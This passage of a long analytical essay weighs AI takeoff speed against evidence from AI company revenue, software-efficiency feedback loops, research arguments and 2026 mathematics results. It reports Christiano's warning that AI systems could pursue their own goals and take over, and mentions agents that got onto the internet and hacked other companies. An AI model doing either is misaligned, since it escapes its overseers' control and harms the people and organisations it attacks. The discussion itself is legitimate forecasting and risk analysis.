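In this calculation, revenue matters only because it pays for chips. A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and, if they divide the work perfectly, complete each doubling in half the time. But the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one stays the same. A lab with $1 trillion in sales and an *r* of 0.7 would start quickly and then slow down, while a much poorer lab with an *r* of 2 would start slowly and speed up.

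An example that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Davidson shows how quickly a takeoff could begin. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If ideas become a hundred times harder to find before AGI, a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. The chips that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it using a tenth of their capacity. If the work could be divided perfectly among the copies, they would finish it in about two weeks. Davidson estimates about a month.

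### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates from computer chess (Erdil and colleagues), image recognition (Davidson and Houlden), and image recognition and language models (Ho and Whitfill), and adds a new one. The last two columns below, calculated from the formula, show how the time per doubling changes and how much software must improve before progress is ten times as fast.

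| Evidence | Central *r* | Range | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Software improvement needed for tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | Never reached |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | About 2 million billion times |
| Image recognition, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 1 million times |
| Image recognition, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | About 70,000 times |
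| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | About 130 times |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Judging by the last column, it also matters how far *r* is above 1. With an *r* of 1.07, the loop accelerates in principle, but software would probably reach its limits long before the acceleration mattered. With an *r* of 1.89, a hundredfold improvement in software is nearly enough to make progress ten times as fast.

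Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

Tadepalli's own estimate starts from the efficiency of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a lab has, whereas Davidson and Houlden use the efficiency of training it. Running efficiency alone would give an *r* of about 1.36, but the data cover only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools them with three estimates of training efficiency. In the pooled estimate, efficiency at fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

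Tadepalli also disputes the assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Earlier models make that assumption, including one by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to do a growing share of research tasks and also become more efficient at those it can already do. If the share stops growing, human work on the remaining tasks limits progress. If efficiency stops growing, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

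The strength of the first limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, a model of automation and growth from the research group Epoch AI. With that elasticity, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks makes research at most about six times as fast. On 90 percent of tasks, the limit is about 370 times, so research could still accelerate greatly with a few tasks left unautomated.

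Tadepalli estimates the growing share of tasks from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The central estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above the 1 required for an explosion, so the other condition, cheaper AI, is more likely to be the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only cover the range of published evidence. The speed of efficiency gains accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

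Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which Davidson also co-wrote, gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These are years of progress at recent rates, which include the contribution of additional chips.

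Critics also question how growth accelerates in these models. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that in the usual equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Equally simple equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to build and deploy its successor, falls towards zero.

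In the example with an *r* of 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so labs would have to shorten them, improve models without retraining them, or make bigger gains in each generation. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to also speed up training. Ord's argument makes the most extreme takeoffs less likely, but a loop whose generation time stops shrinking at a few weeks could still change the world very quickly.

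### Whether research needs more chips

The largest dispute is over experiments. Researchers test new algorithms by running them, which takes computing power. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips will spend most of their time waiting.

Chan and colleagues review limited evidence, which suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible under that condition. It is unclear whether the condition holds. A small experiment may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolations. Tadepalli leaves out experiments, so the 49 percent does not account for this bottleneck. Estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing power range from not at all to quite easily.

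*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the case for an explosion depends on weak data and misspecified models. It reports some evidence of increasing returns to software research but describes it as highly uncertain, and proposes targeted experiments to settle this. Labs could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

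The answer determines how closely takeoff depends on revenue. If research needs ever more chips, somebody has to keep paying for them, so progress depends on sales and on investors' expectations of sales. This is close to Christiano's mechanism, in which money and capability rise together. But if AI researchers can make do with the chips that earlier revenue paid for, further progress will no longer depend on sales once AI can do the research.

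### Revenue when takeoff begins

Early in 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast revenue at takeoff. He estimated that the leading AI company would have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. He defined AGI as the point at which removing the AIs from AI research would slow it more than removing the people. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, its revenue would reach about $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

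Larsen doubted that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, though he could imagine it. The company's computing power would only about triple in a year, so Anthropic would have to earn about three times as much from each unit of computing. So far revenue has kept up with the tenfold rate, which would have taken it from $10 billion to about $68 billion by the end of October 2026. The actual run rate was $81 billion.

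Larsen set the lower end of the range at $100 billion because AGI seemed unlikely in 2026, which is a judgement about timing rather than about what weak AI can earn. He set the upper end at $10 trillion because a company earning a tenth of world output would probably have AGI already. Critics replied that AI only slightly better than today's might earn that much if it had another decade to spread through the economy. This is a good objection to the upper end as a general rule, but it is less convincing if revenue reaches $10 trillion within two or three years, because companies would not have had time to rebuild their work around a weaker system.

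Unlike the discontinuists whom Christiano criticised in 2023, Larsen has said how much revenue he expects before AGI. His range includes no plateau, and today's revenue is not evidence against that range. The software feedback loop has no plateau either, and the jump begins when AI can do AI research, whether revenue is $100 billion or $5 trillion at that point.

The size of the jump needed to pass the output test depends on revenue. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at $100 trillion, AI substitutes perfectly for people, and revenue equals AI output. World output then doubles within a year if *A* = 1/(*g* − 2), where *A* is initial AI output as a fraction of the rest of the economy and *g* is the factor by which AI output grows that year. If a normal year of AI progress triples revenue, *g* can also be expressed as the number of normal years of progress that would have to happen in one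 year.

| AI revenue before the jump | Growth needed in one year | Normal years of progress in that year |
|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | 765 times | 6.0 |
| $1 trillion | 102 times | 4.2 |
| $10 trillion | 12 times | 2.3 |
| $50 trillion | 4 times | 1.3 |

A jump from today's revenue would have to fit six years of growth into one to pass the output test for a fast takeoff. Forethought puts the chance of fitting more than three years into one at about 60 percent, and more than ten at about 20 percent. A jump from $10 trillion would need only a little over two years' growth. Higher revenue therefore makes it easier for a given acceleration to pass the test, until AI output approaches $100 trillion, because world output will by then have already completed a four-year doubling.

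The calculation favors a fast takeoff because it assumes that customers buy new AI capabilities as soon as they exist. Software can improve a thousandfold in a year if *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes less than 3.6 months, or if *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes less than 1.9 months. But sales would not grow as fast if companies needed years to adopt the improved software. Physical limits matter less at this stage, because Davidson's model allows output to rise fourfold with existing machinery, which leaves room for one doubling within a year, and possibly two.

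High revenue and a sudden jump in capability can therefore coexist if *r* stays well above 1, experiments don't need ever more chips, and AI automates AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy. If *r* is about 1.9, the jump could be large after modest improvements in software. If *r* is close to 1, the jump would probably end before it became dramatic. If *r* is below 1, or if experiments need chips in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone can't produce the jump, and a fast takeoff would have to come from steep growth in chips and sales or from a new kind of AI.

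## The argument that language-model revenue comes from a different kind of AI

Nearly everything that AI companies sell today uses large language models. Byrnes thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will come from a different method that nobody has found yet. If he is right, the revenue since 2023 has paid people to use up the easy improvements in a technology that will not lead to superintelligence. Christiano's mechanism could explain why language models improve smoothly, but it would not be a reason to expect their successor to arrive gradually.

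### What Byrnes thinks language models lack

Byrnes gave his reasons in 2023, after Christiano pressed him to say where language-model revenue would level off. Byrnes thinks of general intelligence as the ability to work out how to do something you don't already know how to do, whereas some people think of it as knowing how to do many things. He wrote that, to a first approximation, a language model holds the concepts that appeared in its training data and is very good at combining them. There are so many possible combinations that a lot of its output is fresh and interesting.

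Byrnes thought language models were much worse at inventing useful concepts that no person has had, and at noticing and resolving conflicts between existing beliefs. A system also has to learn the results permanently to build on them. He granted that language models could do a little of this, but suspected that a model left to repeat the process indefinitely would soon go wrong. A system that could repeat it reliably would keep working things out without help, much as DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself. He found it plausible that such a system would become far more capable than people within a couple of years of researchers learning how to build one.

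Until then, he expected language models mainly to assist skilled people, not replace them. He attributed this to limits in the models' architecture, which he declined to describe, and said he could be wrong. In 2025 he restated the belief, again without arguing for it. Without his reasons, the claim is hard to test, because critics can check only the predictions he draws from it.

*Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) uses the human brain to illustrate the other method. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models don't have it, and that somebody will probably discover it within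 5 to 25 years.

His example of what AGI could do is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. By this standard, Anthropic's $81 billion run rate does not show that its models are close to AGI, because people run the company.

### Why the new method might earn nothing first

Byrnes guesses that once the new method is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and between zero and two years. Thirty person-years is 15 researchers working for two years. He says the *AI 2027* forecast has AI researchers putting in millions of person-years over the same stretch. If a person-year cost $1 million (an invented figure), Byrnes's upper estimate would be $30 million, about two hours of the AI industry's current revenue.

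Byrnes expects so little work because of how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but then, in his view, has trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it can do those things, most of the research is done, and its developers can make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

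Successful language models would make the jump harder to see coming. A new method will struggle to attract customers until it can do something language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. As they improve, the new method has to be more capable before it earns any revenue. On this view, high revenue from today's AI makes it more likely that the next kind will be dangerous by the time anyone pays for it.

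The developers wouldn't need the money either. Byrnes guesses that they could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022, so they would have no data centre to pay for. Engineers would do better to spend their time improving an early version than preparing it for customers. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive before the developers finish testing. Christiano's cycle of earnings, investment and small improvements would therefore never start.

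Byrnes's takeoff does not require a software feedback loop. *AI 2027* assumes that AI becomes steeply harder to improve, but that AIs doing the research increase research effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will be easy to improve over the whole range that matters, so a few people could do it. He says the critical part of the takeoff is over by the time AI is excellent at AI research. The estimates of *r* are therefore little evidence about his scenario, since they come from chess programs, image recognition and language models.

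He challenged gradualists to name an obstacle that would slow the new method down. The obstacle would have to keep the system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments while still letting it do impressive work, and he could not think of one.

Christiano has suggested that safe AI could take up the opportunities a dangerous AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. If so, an economy full of capable language models might leave a newcomer less to exploit. Byrnes replied that the opportunities an AI can find depend on how capable it is, so mediocre AIs could spread through the economy for five years and still leave plenty that only a superintelligence could exploit.

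### Yudkowsky and Soares's threshold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also expect a threshold, but their argument does not depend on language models being the wrong technology. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction, says recent progress in machine learning appears to be bringing human-level AI within reach.

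The book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top rung, which destroys the ladder and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Commercial success gives each company a reason to keep climbing, but being paid for one rung doesn't show that the next is safe. At five times per rung, the rise in AI revenue from $1 billion to $131 billion would be about three rungs.

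Christiano's 2023 argument applies to this ladder. With his range of $10 million to $10 trillion, each rung removes about 12 percent of the original probability of a fast takeoff, but the remaining probability is concentrated on fewer rungs. A reader who began with a 50 percent probability of a fast takeoff would have put the chance that it would begin on the first rung at 6 percent. At $131 billion, that reader's probability of a fast takeoff has fallen to 24 percent, but the chance that it begins on the next rung has risen to 9 percent. So revenue can be evidence against a fast takeoff overall and still raise the probability of one soon.

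The comparison doesn't explain why the top rung would be so different from the one below it. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective from a year later, draws its warnings from the systems that companies are selling and developing now. It covers coding agents that automate hours of work, an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation-state, and OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and hacked other companies. Byrnes doesn't dismiss such dangers, but he thinks language models could not by themselves wipe out humanity and run the world.

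If the threshold lies within the current line of systems, revenue funds the work that leads to it, and Christiano's mechanism applies. Yudkowsky and Soares then need a separate reason to expect a jump, such as Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. Byrnes doesn't need one, but his argument depends on language models having a lasting weakness. If they don't, his argument fails and Yudkowsky and Soares's becomes more urgent.

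### How a new method could still arrive gradually

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of any new method to come first and to run on far more hardware than the finished version. He thinks somebody will use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. The companies that sell language models own the largest clusters and employ many of the people who know how to use them. A small group with a better idea would therefore have to stay ahead of richer rivals while the idea was still expensive to run.

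Challenged to name an obstacle, Greenblatt answered that a new system might at first need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Closing that gap would take research. In the meantime, customers would have reason to pay for the system, at least for the tasks it did best.

He also doubted that an idea can be perfected quickly just because it is simple. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers still needed many years to get from the idea to current systems. A system that learns by playing itself doesn't necessarily surpass people quickly either. Greenblatt estimated from DeepMind's Go results that going from a skilled player to one far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He put that gain at about 5.5 standard deviations, a measure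 of how widely people's abilities vary. When AI matches top people at other work, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

Language-model revenue might pay for data centres that developers could later use for a different kind of AI. They could then start using the new method earlier, while it is still inefficient, which would make its arrival more gradual. The later stages of takeoff could also be faster, because developers would not have to wait for chips. Greenblatt acknowledged that scaling up could be fast, especially if those data centres were still available.

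Developers could also combine early versions of the method with language models, so its first gains would fit existing trends. Byrnes doubts this would work. He imagines giving a thoughtful person, Alice, a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. He expects it would hinder her understanding, since she would no longer stop to ask what they meant. Greenblatt replies that people learn from imitation, and that developers could find better ways to use it than evolution did.

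Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each helped on their own. If there are 20 parts, researchers might find a few, build an expensive or mediocre AGI, and spend years looking for the rest. A different participant answered that engineers built the first steam engines in stages that each worked, but someone copying a modern engine part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. The same could happen to people who reverse-engineer the brain.

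Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years or less concerns an algorithm that nobody has seen, so nobody can check it directly. Greenblatt's examples at least come from methods that people have developed, and they suggest that early versions are usually inefficient. But his argument requires a large company to recognise the method while it is still inefficient. Companies may ignore early versions if language models can do the same things better.

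Capable AI may also find the new method before people do. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagined a language model reading the neuroscience literature, extracting useful algorithms and testing them in new AI designs. Byrnes expected language models to be helpful research tools, like search engines, rather than independent researchers. He said he was not sure he would care even if they did find the method by themselves, because his work is about what happens after the method is found.

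A language model that could discover a new kind of AI could do many other kinds of valuable research, so large earnings and large changes in science would probably come first. But its owner could run many copies of it to improve the new method, which might shorten the time between a weak first version and a superintelligence.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira early in 2026, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", saying it wrongly implied that language models would stop improving at everything. He pointed out that chess programs are still getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the human brain in some respects. He said they struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies have commissioned. He had never held a strong view about how far they would get, but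 supposed that their abilities would have surprised him if he had guessed.

With this change, the revenue record is weaker evidence about his view. A general plateau in ability would eventually limit sales, but a weakness at novel work would do so only if customers need novel work. Shapira objected that novelty was no longer much of a barrier, because the models could program anything. But Byrnes still expects the economy to look fairly ordinary when superintelligence arrives, and he would be wrong if language models transformed it first.

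Proofs of open problems test the claim about novelty more directly than sales do, because a model can't copy them from its training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

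OpenAI's results from October involved less human guidance. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

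On the same day as the manuscripts, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results are strong evidence against Byrnes's 2023 expectation that language models would mainly assist skilled people, at least in mathematics. They also weaken the claim that the models only recombine known concepts. The new construction could still be described as a combination of older ideas, but so could most human mathematics. Christiano predicted in 2023 that people who were "shameless enough" could keep explaining away each achievement this way indefinitely.

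The claim about a stable loop is harder to settle. Byrnes expected a model that kept building on its own ideas to go wrong, but in mathematics a program like Lean can reject every mistaken step. No program can check a business strategy or a theory of history this way. Byrnes also required the system to learn its discoveries permanently. A model that invents a construction in one session can't use it in the next unless somebody supplies the proof or trains the model on it. A lab can do both, so new ideas might accumulate from one model to the next over months even if no single model can keep learning by itself.

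In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. He noted that nobody had proved the hypothesis, even though a proof would bring a $1 million prize and lasting fame. He was not sure that billions of dollars of effort would have been enough. Seventeen months later, an industry that had spent far more than that on general-purpose AI produced a proof. This is some evidence for the gradualist reply that well-funded research, with AI's help, can find ideas that people have long missed.

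Byrnes had also remarked that many proofs are elegant in hindsight but take a lot of work to discover. Five days after the first version, a second version appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Line counts depend on how people write Lean, and 76,000 lines is still long. But the search for a proof evidently produced far more material than the finished argument needed, and something similar could be true of the search for a new AI method.

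The proof also resolves one of the forecasts from 2021, since it came before the world economy had sustained growth of 7 percent a year. On the odds Christiano and Yudkowsky gave then, it favours Yudkowsky's view by between 1.2 and 2 to 1. If this evidence is independent of the revenue evidence, it would raise a reader's probability of a fast takeoff from 24 percent to between 27 and 38 percent. The proof therefore makes a jump slightly more likely, even though Byrnes's reason for expecting one is now less likely to be right.

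Byrnes has not changed his main view. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), posted two weeks after the Riemann proof, he repeated his claim that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano now thinks superintelligence could come very soon without a brain-like method. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described the lectures as a three-year alarm bell. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

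He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In an interview a few days after the lectures, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

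Someone can hold these views and still expect AI capabilities to improve gradually. Christiano's 2018 argument was about what comes before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and he did not claim that the process would start late or end safely. Another participant in the takeoff debate expects progress to be smooth but brief. They think superintelligence will probably arrive before 2029, preceded by slightly weaker systems, but so soon after the first transformative ones that world economic growth may not reach 25 percent a year first.

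But Christiano's short forecast fits poorly with his older economic predictions. He had expected AI to raise annual growth to something like 50 percent years before it became incredibly powerful. He had also expected revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth became explosive. If superintelligence arrives within a year and revenue only triples by then, revenue will be about $400 billion. One critic concluded that anyone who expects superintelligence soon, when AI has changed the world so little, is predicting what Christiano would have called a fast takeoff.

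If factories and power plants took years to build, world output might still double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would then count as slow by the output test. Christiano's revenue forecast would still be wrong, because superintelligence would have arrived when AI revenue was a few percent of what he expected to see first.

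## What revenue, investment and capability did from 2021 to late 2026

Anthropic had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The filing gives the revenue the company has booked, which makes it the best record of AI sales so far. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from people who attended its investor calls or saw the documents.

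Anthropic's run rate was only about $10 million at the end of 2022, according to Larsen's account of tenfold yearly growth. Its revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and nearly $4.6 billion in the whole year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026, according to the amended filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

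OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and reached $10 billion in the third (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from these growth rates.

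| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $4.8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | about $10.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

The two companies' combined revenue in the summer of 2026 was between five and six times what it had been a year earlier. It grew by roughly 45 percent a quarter up to March 2026, by 76 percent in the spring and by 47 percent in the summer. For comparison, revenue that doubles every year grows by 19 percent a quarter.

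Each company's growth was less even. Anthropic's was about 130 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's was slow when Anthropic's was fastest, and picked up as Anthropic's slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models were weaker in practice than its rivals'. Customers can switch between similar products, so a company's sales depend partly on how its models compare with its competitors'. The combined total is therefore a better guide to demand for AI than either company's sales alone.

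Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026)). It was $81 billion on 31 October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's projection (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)).

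### What the $131 billion total counts

The combined run rate of $131 billion is Anthropic's $81 billion plus OpenAI's $50 billion. Four times the two companies' third-quarter revenue is $108 billion, and most of the difference comes from growth during and after that quarter.

OpenAI's share of the total depends heavily on accounting. In September 2026 several outlets reported that its run rate was about $70 billion, but in October the reported figure fell to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) attributed the difference to a miscalculation by investors. Mills (2026) gave a better explanation in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the higher figure counted sales through cloud partners in full, as Anthropic does.

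Suppose customers spend $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners, and OpenAI receives a fifth of it. OpenAI would report $5 billion in revenue from these sales under its own method and $25 billion under Anthropic's, with no change in what customers use or pay.

Using Anthropic's method for both companies would give a total of about $151 billion. Using OpenAI's method for both would give less than $131 billion, by an amount that depends on how much Anthropic sells through cloud providers. The choice hardly affects the argument about takeoff, because on Christiano's original assumptions the likelihood ratio against a fast takeoff is 3.1 at $108 billion, 3.2 at $131 billion and 3.3 at $151 billion.

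Confusing a run rate with a year's revenue can cause a larger error. Quartz (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic had $10 billion in annual revenue in 2025, more than twice what the company later reported to the SEC.

The total also leaves out every other seller of general-purpose AI, including Google and the Chinese labs. Adding the cloud providers' AI sales would count some money twice, because Anthropic's figure already includes the share of each payment that its partners keep.

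### Coding income and the 2021 test

The Codex model that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about in 2021 became the basis of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft's GitHub began selling in 2022 for $10 a month. Christiano thought Codex's revenue might double annually from $10 million a year. At Copilot's price, $10 million a year requires about 83,000 subscribers, and the $320 million a year reached after five doublings would require about 2.7 million.

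Early versions of Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of a program. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, takes instructions in ordinary language and does much more of the programming itself. Patience attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion to Claude Code and adoption by large companies. He doesn't separate their effects, and the two overlap.

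Indirect evidence suggests that other uses bring in much less. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's product for large organisations who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). An $81 billion run rate would require at least 90 million such users. Programmers, and companies that run the models inside their own software, probably bring in most of the money.

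We can score Christiano's suggestion without knowing exactly how much of the $38 billion that Anthropic added between December and May came from coding. Compared with the $320 million, a tenth would be about twelve times as much, at $3.8 billion, and half would be about sixty times as much, at $19 billion.

So coding income grew far faster than a yearly doubling. It is harder to say whether it grew smoothly. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's sales should have taken between eight and nine months to go from $9 billion to $47 billion, but they took five. By the end of October they were less than two months ahead of that trend. The jump was tiny on this measure, but the measure is very unlikely to show a large jump when the trend is this steep, because sales would have to be ten billion times above the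 trend to be ten years ahead of it.

The quarterly figures are more informative. The two companies' combined revenue looks like a steep exponential with one fast quarter. Anthropic's revenue alone looks jumpier because its growth roughly tripled for two quarters and then fell back.

The bets that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed have different winners. Yudkowsky first offered to bet on anything except Christiano's smooth path, and he would win on those terms because revenue ended up far above that path. Under Yudkowsky's second proposal, Christiano would win if revenue followed a smooth exponential, however steep. Combined revenue favours Christiano on those terms, but Anthropic's alone could be argued either way. Yudkowsky had also said that he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Widespread adoption took about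 four years, so he can claim little credit for predicting it.

Christiano expected too little money from weak AI, but the size of his error is still evidence for his broader view, because his argument against a jump requires weak AI to earn a great deal. The speed of growth is less reassuring. The two companies' sales grew more than fivefold, and growth above about threefold a year, if it lasts, leads to a fast takeoff by the output test.

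Claude Code is also relevant to Christiano's question about products worth $100 billion a year that appear without warning. Within about a year of its release, it had helped add tens of billions of dollars to Anthropic's run rate, making it closer to such a product than anything that existed in 2021. But Copilot and other assistants had already been on sale for years, and anyone who extrapolated Anthropic's growth in December would have expected a run rate above $20 billion by May.

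Yudkowsky had worried that competition among similar coding models would leave each of them earning much less than it was worth to customers. This has started to happen. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If a customer pays 40 percent less for the same work, revenue from that work falls even though the AI is just as useful, so sales can understate progress.

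The clearest evidence against his regulation argument is that general-purpose AI has become an ordinary business expense. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September, and about 250 of them paid at least $10 million, according to EconoTimes. Little of this spending was on AI companions, his example of a very large but lightly regulated market.

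### The 2023 forecast

In 2023 Christiano expected AI revenue of about $1 billion that year and $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Revenue passed $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion that year, and OpenAI's was about $3.4 billion in the third quarter alone. If OpenAI's fourth quarter was no worse than its third, the two companies' combined revenue was more than $11 billion, even without counting OpenAI's first half.

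The forecast was right for the earlier date but much too low for the later one. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)), and OpenAI's was about $22.4 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, their combined 2026 revenue will be about $83 billion, more than eight times his figure.

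He also thought 2023 technology could earn between $10 billion and $100 billion a year without further progress. The record doesn't show whether he was right, because the models kept improving and customers bought the improved ones.

Christiano deserves credit for publishing a number and getting the order of magnitude right two years ahead. His accuracy counts for less as evidence against the discontinuists, because they published no number of their own that turned out worse.

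### Whether spending followed revenue or the hope of it

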